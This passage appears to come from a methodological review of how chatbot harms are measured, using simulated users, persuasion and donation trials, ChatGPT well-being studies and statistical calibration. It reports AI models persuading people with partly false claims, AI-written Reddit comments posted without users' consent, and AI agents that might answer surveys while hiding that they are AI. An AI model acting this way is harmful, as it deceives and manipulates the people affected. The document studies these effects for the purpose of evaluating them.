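The errors had no consistent direction that a researcher could correct for. Going from uncertain to certain wording raised people's reliance by 77 points but Mistral Small's by only 32. Qwen 72B exaggerated the effect of the subject. When the agent sounded certain, Qwen relied on it 53 points more in mathematics than in law, compared with 7 points for people. Simulated survey experiments usually exaggerate effects, but halving every effect to correct for that would have moved Mistral Small's wording effect even further from people's.

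Giving the models varied personalities didn't solve the problem either. Wang and Hu had one of the small models, Phi 3.5 mini, play a range of people with different habits of checking answers. Its average error on the rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, lower than Mistral Small's, but its error on differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

This replay should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. It tested openly available models of modest size, not the leading commercial ones, which might do better. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more faithfully. Wang and Hu had only the published averages, not individual choices, so they had to guess which question went with which phrase and assume that choices were independent when estimating the variation between human samples. The human benchmark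 is a single study of 50 people. Wang and Hu also disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the text, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the work. Repeating it would take little computing time, since the part they timed took about seven minutes on one high-end chip.

### Drawing out behaviour and measuring reactions

Simulated users have worked better when researchers use them only to prompt a chatbot's replies, and ask real people how they react. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which covers 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, including claiming to have a body or feelings, expressing empathy, and saying "I". These behaviours matter for safety because people who see a chatbot as human may overestimate its abilities, confide in it or become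 attached to it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user. It opened each conversation with a remark written to invite the behaviour being tested, such as saying that it felt burnt out and asking what the chatbot had most enjoyed as a child. Each of four chatbots had 960 conversations of five turns, and three LLM judges labelled every reply by majority vote. The simulated user was useful because, for nine of the 14 behaviours, a test that stopped after one reply would have missed at least half of the first appearances.

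The researchers then checked the simulated test's scores against real people's ratings. They made two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one that showed many of the behaviours in the test and one that showed few, and randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one of them for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point questionnaire about how human the chatbot seemed, the first version averaged 4.0 and the second 3.25. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the first version would give the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

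The participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and software estimated how far their wording treated it as a person. The humanlike group scored higher on this measure too, but the difference was much smaller. By the same calculation from the published test statistic, a description from the humanlike group would score higher only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

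This is good evidence that the benchmark counts something people notice, at least when the difference is large. The researchers deliberately made the two versions extreme, but the four commercial chatbots had similar scores, and the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice such small differences. Seeming human also isn't a harm in itself. A benchmark of emotional dependence would need a further study showing that people become more dependent on chatbots that score higher.

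The human study also doesn't test whether simulated users react as people do, because it didn't collect the simulated user's impressions. The approach works partly because the simulator only has to keep a plausible conversation going, which current models can do. It doesn't have to form a belief or decide whom to trust.

### When a substitute gives the right effect

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains two conditions that would justify a researcher in using a model's reactions in place of people's. It draws on mathematical results in *Large Language Models* (Ludwig and colleagues, 2024).

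One condition is that the model hasn't been trained on the scenarios, because otherwise it may reproduce published results instead of predicting new ones. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose training data are public, or experiments more recent than the model. They can also list every scenario they want to draw conclusions about and test a random sample on people. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole list, even if the model has memorised part of it. Rel-A.I. took its questions on the five subjects from the public benchmark MMLU, so the models in the replay may have been trained on answers that the human players did not know.

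The other condition is that the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the study compares. Suppose that 30% of people accept a wrong answer from a neutral chatbot and 40% accept it from a friendly one, so friendliness adds 10 points. A simulation gives 25% for the neutral chatbot and 45% for the friendly one. Its errors are −5 and +5 points, which average zero, so a check on its overall accuracy would find nothing wrong. But it puts the effect of friendliness at 20 points, twice the true figure. The general rule is

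estimated effect = true effect + (error with friendly chatbot − error with neutral chatbot),

which here gives 10 + (5 − (−5)) = 20.

If the two errors were reversed, the simulation would give 35% for both chatbots, and the researcher would conclude that friendliness is harmless. If the simulation were instead 20 points too low for both, it would give 10% and 20%. Both rates would be badly wrong, but the estimated effect would be exactly right because equal errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

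In the replay, Mistral Small's reliance on the agent, averaged over the five subjects, was 44 points too low when the agent sounded certain and 2 points too high when it sounded unsure. It therefore understated the effect of wording by 45 points. The simulation of shoppers had the same problem with dialect. It used one success rate for both groups of Americans, which implies no gap between them, but the real gap was 11 points.

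Even small errors can substantially distort an estimated effect, because effects are often small too. If friendliness really added 4 points, scoring responses 2 points too low without it and 2 points too high with it would double the estimated effect. Ludwig and colleagues show that an estimate can be invalid even when the model is guaranteed to be close to the truth on every input.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give an example involving models that label text rather than play people. In their computer-generated data, the labels were 90% accurate. Yet a standard statistical analysis using those labels gave substantially biased estimates, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

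An LLM judge can mislead in the same way if its mistakes differ between the chatbots it compares. Suppose two chatbots each manipulate users in 20% of conversations, and the judge labels 90% of each one's conversations correctly. If its mistakes are all false alarms on the first chatbot and all misses on the second, it reports manipulation rates of 30% and 10%.

Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be sure the errors were harmless would hardly need the simulation, because she would already know how people respond. Scientists often rely on a substitute with a good track record in similar cases, so a defender of simulation could call this standard too strict. But a track record helps only if the errors follow a pattern that carries over to the new case. In these studies, the pattern changed with the model, the prompt and the quantity being estimated.

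### How much checking each use needs

Some uses of simulated users need almost no validation against real people. If a chatbot tells a simulated user to stop taking her medicine, a person can confirm that by reading the transcript. Realism matters more if the chatbot behaves well, because real users might have provoked a harmful reply that the simulated ones didn't. To estimate how often such replies occur in practice, researchers would have to run the same chatbot with real people on a sample of the scenarios and compare the counts.

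A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs the simulation to rank them correctly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, easy and hard, from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Agreement among several simulators also helps, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one model, but the simulators may all be too patient. The human testers should include the groups the product will serve. Otherwise the developer may pick a version that is better on average but worse for speakers of a particular dialect.

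Before researchers use a simulator to decide what to test on people next, it needs to have picked out effects of the same kind in earlier experiments, and to have done so better than a simple rule. Mistral Small doesn't meet that standard for differences between subjects. It would correctly have suggested studying confident wording, but a researcher could have guessed that too. Testing a few of the simulator's rejected options on people as well would help show what the shortlist is missing.

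Estimating the size of a harm requires much more. To confirm that a simulation has the effect of friendliness right to within 5 points, researchers first have to measure the true effect that precisely. For a rise from 30% to 40%, that takes

n = 1.96² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.05² ≈ 690 people per group.

Once researchers have studied those 1,380 people, they have already answered the question, so the simulation has saved them no money. It could save money only on later questions, such as the effect of a slightly different kind of friendliness, and only if they had tested it on enough related effects to know how much its errors vary. No simulator in these studies has passed such a test for reliance, manipulation or false beliefs, and researchers can't run one for harms too serious to produce in people.

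## Do results from experiments hold in ordinary life?

Experiments on real people avoid the errors of a simulator, but the participants are volunteers who are paid for their attention. Many can guess what the experiment is about, and few lose anything if the chatbot misleads them. Critics therefore doubt that the results apply to people who use a chatbot at home for their own reasons.

### Paid attention and polite answers

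Research on political persuasion is a good test of these doubts because the experiments are large and some followed people for months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after one of 19 language models argued for it in conversation. On average, opinion moved 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion 15.9 points.

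A language model with web search checked 466,769 of the claims made in these conversations and rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. The most persuasive prompt told the model to argue from facts and evidence, but it made some models less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o passed the check, compared with 78% under other prompts. Participants therefore saw many false claims, but the study mainly measured their agreement with the political statement, so the results don't show how many of the false claims they believed.

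The first objection is that nobody would have such a conversation without pay. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests they were interested once they had started, but not that they would have started unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

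The amount of harm depends heavily on how many people use the chatbot. Suppose a campaign offers a persuasive chatbot to a whole town, 5% of the residents talk to it for nine minutes, and they shift by 9.4 points on average, as the paid participants did. The average shift across the town is then 0.05 × 9.4, or about half a point. Even if the experiment is exactly right about the people who talk to the chatbot, it provides little evidence about the effect on the town, because it didn't measure how many people would talk to it.

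The second objection is that participants guess the study's purpose. After nine minutes of hearing why she should support a policy, a participant may report more support out of politeness. Comparing two persuaders helps, since politeness should raise reported support for the policy in both cases. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Politeness could explain that gap only if people were more polite to the AI, perhaps because it wrote much longer messages.

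Another check is whether the effects last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the political statements, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please.

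The argument works for the 1.9 points that remained, but it's unclear whether the other 11 were persuasion that wore off or only politeness. Either way, a rating taken straight after a chat greatly overstates the chat's effect on the same person's views the next year. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the loss may come early.

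### Real money in small amounts

The third objection is that people give up nothing by stating an opinion. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and Wagner's team had each person chat with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The team then gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

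The difference of 14.7 pence has an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so the AI clearly did better than the fundraisers. The claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the fundraisers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The fundraisers might also have done better with their usual methods, since the experiment required them to type, didn't let them paste in prepared text, and didn't let them start a reply until their partner had finished.

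This is good evidence that AI can change what people do with real money, at least when they are giving from a pound they have just received to a respected charity, but weaker evidence about what they do with their savings. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

A related study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured whether people signed real petitions. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

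The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies in that experiment. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but the least effective at getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between effects on opinion and effects on signing across the 15 conditions of their first experiment. With so few conditions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible. A further analysis suggests why the two effects might be unrelated. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A study of manipulation that counts only changed minds would miss cases where a chatbot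 pushes someone to act on a view they already hold.

### A month of ChatGPT, assigned or chosen

Even a ten-month follow-up provides little evidence about long use if each conversation lasted only a few minutes. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to address duration by studying ChatGPT in two ways. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed ordinary use and summarised a 28-day randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported the trial in full.

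To study ordinary use, the team had software search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. No researcher read the conversations. The team paid special attention to "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, on at least one day. More than 4,000 users also answered a short survey.

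The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so most used it little more than required. Anyone who quit because the chats upset them would be missing from the results.

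In both studies, emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users. In the trial, those who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. On the platform, power users showed every kind of cue more often than other users, and some kinds more than twice as often.

That agreement between the trial and the logs doesn't help to establish cause, because people chose their own level of use in both. Trial participants with less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so isolation may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so the two share about 5% of their variation.

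The studies disagree about whether voice conversations are more emotional than text. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations had the most emotional content overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact choose voice. If so, an analyst with only the logs would have mistaken a difference between users for an effect of voice.

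That is a strong argument for randomising, but nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. The trial therefore measures the effect of voice mode on people who mostly would not have chosen it, and the effect may differ for a lonely person who seeks it out.

Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent, but this adjustment could hide harm. The type of chatbot affected how long people used it, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. If a voice harms people only by keeping them talking longer, comparing voice and text users who talked for the same time would miss all of that harm. A regulator deciding whether voice is safe would need the total effect, including any effect of the extra minutes.

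The two studies can't be compared on several points. The trial's heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while the power users in the platform analysis were among the heaviest users of a product with about 400 million weekly users. Only the trial measured loneliness with a standard questionnaire at the start and end. Neither study shows whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely after the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

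### Participants who bring their own AI

Online experiments now face another problem because participants may have a language model write their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked for this in July and August 2025 by giving 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recording their keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. Fewer than 10% of participants recruited through Prolific appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% of those recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Hackenburg's teams used Prolific for the 2025 experiments and the contest with expert persuaders.

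These figures are estimates, since the researchers couldn't be sure who had used AI. They also couldn't distinguish someone who had a model make up her opinion from someone who had it correct her grammar. A person who pastes in a written answer may still choose her own ratings on a slider, so if 10% of participants used AI, that doesn't mean 10% of the ratings are false.

Where AI does replace the person, it can push the result either way. Suppose an argument moves real people by 10 points and AI answers for 10% of the sample. If the AI never changes its rating, the measured effect is 9 points. If it is agreeable and moves by 40, the measured effect is

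0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 points.

When AI answers for 80% of the sample, the same two cases give 2 points and 34 points. To correct for this, researchers would need to know both how many of their respondents were AI and how that AI responds.

An AI agent that completes the whole survey by itself would be a more serious threat. Xu and Malkin cite several papers, including Westwood (2025), as evidence that language models can pass the usual attention checks. They saw no autonomous agents among their own participants. When they tested agents built on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that weren't meant for them, but a dishonest respondent can look for one that will take the survey without disclosing that it is AI.

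The remedies are imperfect. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that any of them did, but so few people on Prolific used it even without the request that asking may have made no difference. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste made the data worse. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including questions designed to expose AI use. Hackenburg and Wagner's team disabled copy and paste and excluded people who failed an engagement check, which should have reduced the problem. Results from Mechanical Turk without such checks now generally deserve little trust.

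AI use in the comparison group causes a different error, making the measured effect too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of models by comparison groups among the threats to a trial's internal validity. Suppose a chatbot lowers people's scores on a knowledge test by 10 points, everyone assigned to it uses it, and 30% of the comparison group secretly do too. The measured difference is only 7 points. If researchers learn that 30% used it, they can divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the 10-point effect, provided that the chatbot affects secret users as much as everyone else.

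That correction doesn't help if people refuse to take part. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported this problem in its 2026 account of a trial with software developers, some of whom were unwilling to work without AI. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half 10%. If everyone in the first half declines to join, the trial will show a saving of 10%, when the true average is 25%.

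The same selection would affect a trial of emotional dependence. The people most attached to a chatbot are the least likely to agree to give it up for a month, so a trial with a chatbot-free group could leave out the people researchers most want to study. Researchers can still compare one chatbot with another, as OpenAI and MIT did. That helps a developer choose which version to release, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether users would be better off without either.

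### Realism and consent

Experiments differ from ordinary life partly because researchers have duties to the people they study. In the DeepMind trials, Akbulut and colleagues measured only mild stand-ins for harm, and ended with a video explaining the deception and a quiz that participants had to pass. This debriefing protects participants, but it means that a later follow-up could measure only the combined lasting effect of the manipulation and the correction.

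Researchers at the University of Zurich made an experiment more realistic by not asking participants for consent. In the experiment, which came to light in 2025, they posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a discussion site, to see whether the comments would change people's minds. The users had chosen to be on the site, were discussing subjects they cared about, and weren't paid. Because they weren't told about the study, they couldn't try to guess its purpose.

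No design would have let the Zurich researchers both get users' consent and observe their ordinary behavior. If users had known about the study, they would have read the comments differently, and some would have stayed away. But the researchers chose to deceive people, who couldn't withdraw from a study they didn't know they were in. A defender could say that Reddit users meet strangers with hidden motives every day, but the study added to that deception. Experiments without consent may also make it harder to recruit people for honest ones.

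OpenAI's own platform is the most realistic setting for experiments on its users' emotional well-being, but the company chose not to run them there without consent. Phang and colleagues think that a platform's users should know about, and opt in to, any such experiment, which is one reason they ran a separate trial.

Partial consent is a compromise. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, participants agreed to take part in a study but did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. This resembled online life in one important way, since people there often can't tell either, but it couldn't recreate the situation of someone who doesn't know that anyone is trying to persuade her.

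Researchers can also randomise a protection instead of a harm. They cannot ethically assign people a chatbot that encourages delusions, but if nobody knows whether a new safeguard against such replies works, they can give it to a random half of consenting users first. Any difference between the groups estimates how much harm the safeguard prevents, without making the chatbot worse for anyone. Withholding the safeguard becomes unethical once the evidence shows that it works, so the trial needs a rule for stopping early.

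### Which findings outlive the model

A trial can take longer than the useful life of the model it tests. Xu and Malkin note that every major AI company released new models between the end of their data collection and the end of their analysis. The problem is worse for studies of whether effects last, because when a study measures what people think ten months after a conversation, the model they talked to is already at least ten months old.

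A model can also change while keeping the same name. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The later version moved opinion 3.5 points further, a bigger gain than the 1.6 points they would expect from training a model with ten times the computing power. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate. So a figure for how persuasive or truthful "GPT-4o" is could be out of date within eight months.

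Findings about people may stay valid longer than findings about models. Xu and Malkin argue this for their own study, since it examined how people use models and not only the models themselves. Their argument is only partly convincing, because their estimate that fewer than 10% of Prolific participants used AI reflects the habits of one summer, before AI agents that operate a web browser were widely available. Those habits could change as fast as the products do.

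A better sign that a finding will last is that it already holds for different models and for human persuaders. Hackenburg and Wagner's team found that persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more. Across 13 groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. An experiment supports the idea that volume matters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

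The same experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing false claims during a chat. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This reflects how much a reader can check in a few minutes, which a new model wouldn't obviously change. It could change if chat programs checked claims automatically, or if people learned to distrust a long list of facts.

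Later models' effects on opinion will probably also shrink over the following months, since the effects of both AI and human persuaders did. The sizes of the effects, the ranking of models and the size of AI's lead over people are less likely to hold. Findings from one company's product are hardest to extend to other products. Fang and colleagues warn that their results depend on ChatGPT's interface and safeguards, and that other companies may have fewer safeguards or design their chatbots for different kinds of conversation.

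An old trial is still useful after new models come out, but it supports a different claim. The 2025 persuasion experiments no longer measure how persuasive the best available model is. They still show that a short conversation with an AI could shift political opinions by about 9 points, which is enough to refute the claim that AI can't persuade. A finding of no harm goes out of date sooner, because a newer model may cause harm that the old one couldn't.

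### Running the same comparison twice

Researchers could test how well an experimental result holds in ordinary life by comparing the same two versions of a chatbot among paid participants and among its ordinary users at the same time. Suppose a company has made its chatbot less flattering. A random half of a group of consenting users would get the new version first, in the usual app, and use it as they normally do. Meanwhile, paid participants would talk to one version or the other for 15 minutes. Both groups would answer the same questions afterwards, and again one month and ten months later.

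If the new version made paid volunteers one point less sure, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right in a quarrel, and made ordinary users 0.3 points less sure, the experiment would have overstated the effect about threefold. One comparison between an experiment and ordinary use is weak evidence about how much other experiments overstate effects. But if several comparisons, with different models and different harms, all gave ratios near three, researchers could reasonably divide the result of the next paid experiment by three. If the ratios ranged from one to ten, or if some effects changed direction, researchers would need to test each important claim in ordinary use.

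A study of ordinary users would need a large sample. In the town example, the average shift was about half a point on a 100-point scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect), a study would need 40,000 people per group to detect it. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but a company with millions of users could.

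The company would also have to let outsiders choose which outcomes to measure and let them publish the results. It should report how users who agree to take part differ from those who refuse in age, country and amount of use, using totals that don't identify anyone. Country matters because participants in India often responded differently from British and American participants in the DeepMind trials. The comparison would show which users the study underrepresents, although groups that match on these measures could still react differently.

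## Can cheap evidence be corrected with a little human data?

Few companies will recruit 40,000 users per group each time they change a chatbot, and simulated users are too unreliable to replace them without checks. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two proposals for using fewer people. Under "simulate-then-validate", researchers use simulated people to decide what to test, then draw their conclusions only from real people. Under "statistical calibration", they keep the simulated answers in the final estimate and use a small human sample to correct the bias.

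Simulate-then-validate is the safer of the two because the result comes only from the human trial, so the simulation's errors can't distort it. If a simulation picks a poor warning label out of 50, the trial will show that the label doesn't work, and the company has wasted one trial. Choosing the label this way also doesn't bias the trial, since the simulation didn't use the participants' answers. A small human pilot can be a worse way to choose a label, because the one that looks best among 20 people often does so by luck.

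But most effects in behavioural research are small, and simulations are least reliable when effects are small. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments, on situations such as bargaining over a mug, that correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two failures were among the smaller ones. A simulated ranking of 50 labels may therefore separate good labels from bad ones without showing which of the top ten is best. Hullman's team suggest that laboratories routinely publish how they used simulation alongside the later human results, so that others can learn how coarse such rankings are.

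### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose a developer has collected 10,200 wrong answers from its chatbot and wants to know how often people would accept one. It picks 200 at random and shows each to a different person. It also uses a language model to simulate a user's response to all 10,200. The people accept 40% of the 200 answers, while the simulated users accept 55% of the same 200 and 57% of the other 10,000.

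The simulated figure of 57% is clearly too high, but the developer can still use it. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the average as

human average − λ × (simulated average on the human sample's items − simulated average on the large set).

The number λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40 − (55 − 57) = 42%. With λ = 0.5, it is 40 − 0.5 × (55 − 57) = 41%. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the simulation and reports 40%.

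The simulated users were 15 points too trusting on the 200 answers, but this error doesn't affect the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated averages. That difference suggests the 200 answers happened to be slightly less convincing than the rest, so the human average is probably a little low. The method works even if the simulation's errors vary from answer to answer. Because the answers people saw were chosen at random, those errors affect both simulated averages equally, apart from chance differences.

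This works only if the 200 answers are a random sample of the whole set and the model that plays the user hasn't learned from the 200 human responses. The result also applies only to the kind of people who took part. If they were adult crowd workers, 42% is an estimate for adult crowd workers, and simulating 10,000 teenagers wouldn't make it an estimate for teenagers.

### How much precision the simulation adds

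The 200 people's own average was already unbiased, so the only benefit of adding the simulation is a narrower margin of error. Let n be the number of human answers and N the number of simulated answers in the large set. Let σ² be the variance of the human answers, s² the variance of the simulated ones, and c the covariance between them, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of the estimate is then

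σ²/n − 2λc/n + λ²s²(1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance from the human sample alone. The second is what the simulation removes by predicting people's answers, and the third is the noise it adds. The total is smallest when λ = (c/s²) × N/(n + N). If ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers, so that c = ρσs, substituting this value of λ gives

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)).

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this result to work out how many human answers a study needs. The method gives the following results for the developer's 200 people and 10,000 further simulated answers.

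| Correlation ρ | Variance multiplied by | 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 265 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 971 |

Running more simulations hardly helps. However many simulated answers we add, the variance can't fall below 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human answers. At a correlation of 0.2, even a billion simulated answers would make the estimate from 200 people only as precise as one from about 208. The digital twins that Peng's team built would help about that much, since their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at 0.20 on average.

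Reported gains have also been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, a gain of that size would imply a correlation of about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on two American surveys, one about diet and one about political and economic opinions, with 100 human answers to each question. They compared four ways of simulating the other answers. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the way used. With correction and a well-chosen λ, the error fell to around 3–5%. The largest gain was on the diet question, where giving the model a description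 of each person's past habits made 100 human answers as informative as 114. The other 11 combinations of simulation method and question gained between 1% and 6%.

Fixing λ at 1 reduced precision in all 12 combinations. Depending on the method, 100 people then gave only as much precision, on average, as 57 to 68 people would have given without the predictions, because poor predictions at full weight added more noise than they removed. Krsteski and colleagues also found that researchers with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction and few for fine-tuning the simulator.

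Choosing λ from the data doesn't remove this risk entirely. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the adjustable weight, presents the result as never worse than using the human data alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Mani, Xu and colleagues, shows that this holds only for large samples, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the best λ. With n people and normally distributed data, the simulation helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 people and 0.24 for 20. With fewer than 27 people, a simulator with a correlation of 0.2 would make the estimate worse.

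Better models should raise these correlations, but Hullman and colleagues note that no simulator can predict the part of people's answers that changes from one occasion to the next.

Labels on text are easier to predict, so the same correction can save more work when a language model judges replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction to such judges. The judge in the earlier benchmark example caught 80% of manipulative replies and correctly passed 95% of harmless ones, when about 9% of replies were manipulative. By Chen and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no labels, its correlation with the truth is about 0.67. If the judge labelled a much larger set, a developer could get the same precision from about 550 human-labelled replies as from 1,000 without the judge.

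### Borrowing human data from old experiments

Prediction-powered inference still requires people to take part in the new study. A company would save much more if it could calibrate its simulation on past experiments and then run new ones without people. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) examine when that would work in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. An A/B test is a randomised trial of two versions of a product among its users. The researchers work at Spotify, which published a plain-language account, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, in August 2026.

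The researchers used an archive of headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Question headlines lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points on average. In click rates predicted by GPT-4o mini, the fall was 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The researchers averaged ten predictions per headline because random variation in a single prediction would have distorted the results further. They found little sign that the model had memorised the headlines.

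They then used human click rates from other tests in the archive to learn how the model's predictions relate to real clicks, and adjusted the predictions using that relationship. A straight-line adjustment raised the estimate only to 0.056 points. Two methods that can learn curved relationships gave 0.079 and 0.072 points.

With the two flexible methods, the calibrated estimates were only 68% and 62% of the human effect. Spotify concludes that calibration recovered the effect because the remaining gap could be chance, but the data are too imprecise to show that the gap is small. For the better of the two methods, a rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures includes a shortfall of more than four fifths of the effect. Calibration did work better than using the raw predictions, at least on headlines similar to those used to fit it.

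Persson and colleagues identify two assumptions behind this kind of calibration. The first, surrogacy, is that the simulated answer captures everything about the change that affects people. The second, comparability, is that the relation between simulated and human answers is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Researchers can look for failures of both in past data. When Persson's team fitted the calibration on the earliest 80% of the question tests and checked it on the rest, the straight-line method failed and the flexible ones passed. But this check compared average click rates, not the difference between two headlines.

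Neither assumption can be checked for a change that nobody has tested on people. Suppose a company has run 50 trials with people, varying how confidently its assistant words its answers, and has used the results to calibrate simulated users. The calibration may well work for a 51st wording. The company then gives the assistant a memory of past conversations. Real users may feel that the assistant knows them and start to accept its errors, while simulated users with no past conversations have no such reason to accept them. The calibration could pass every check on the 50 trials and still miss this effect.

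Correcting a simulation is even harder when the harm is of a new kind. If the company has measured only whether people accept wrong answers, it has no human data for calibrating a simulation of emotional dependence. It would have to collect some, which could take months if the harm develops slowly.

Spotify warns that a calibration is valid only for one simulator at one time, so it may fail when the provider updates the model that plays the user. Replacing the assistant under test can also make the calibration inaccurate, if people react differently to the new assistant's style and the simulator doesn't reproduce that difference.

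To decide the size of a human pilot, Persson and colleagues weigh its cost against the expected loss from releasing the wrong version. A pilot is worth more when a mistake would cause a large loss, when the new situation overlaps little with the old data, and when the change is unlike earlier ones. Safety researchers often face all three conditions at once. As Spotify acknowledges, headlines, by contrast, are close to ideal for simulation because the changes are all short texts and the outcome is a single click.

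### One question in four stages

Suppose a company wants to know whether replacing its assistant with a new version would increase over-reliance. Before testing, it decides to release the new version only if it can rule out a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of wrong answers that people accept.

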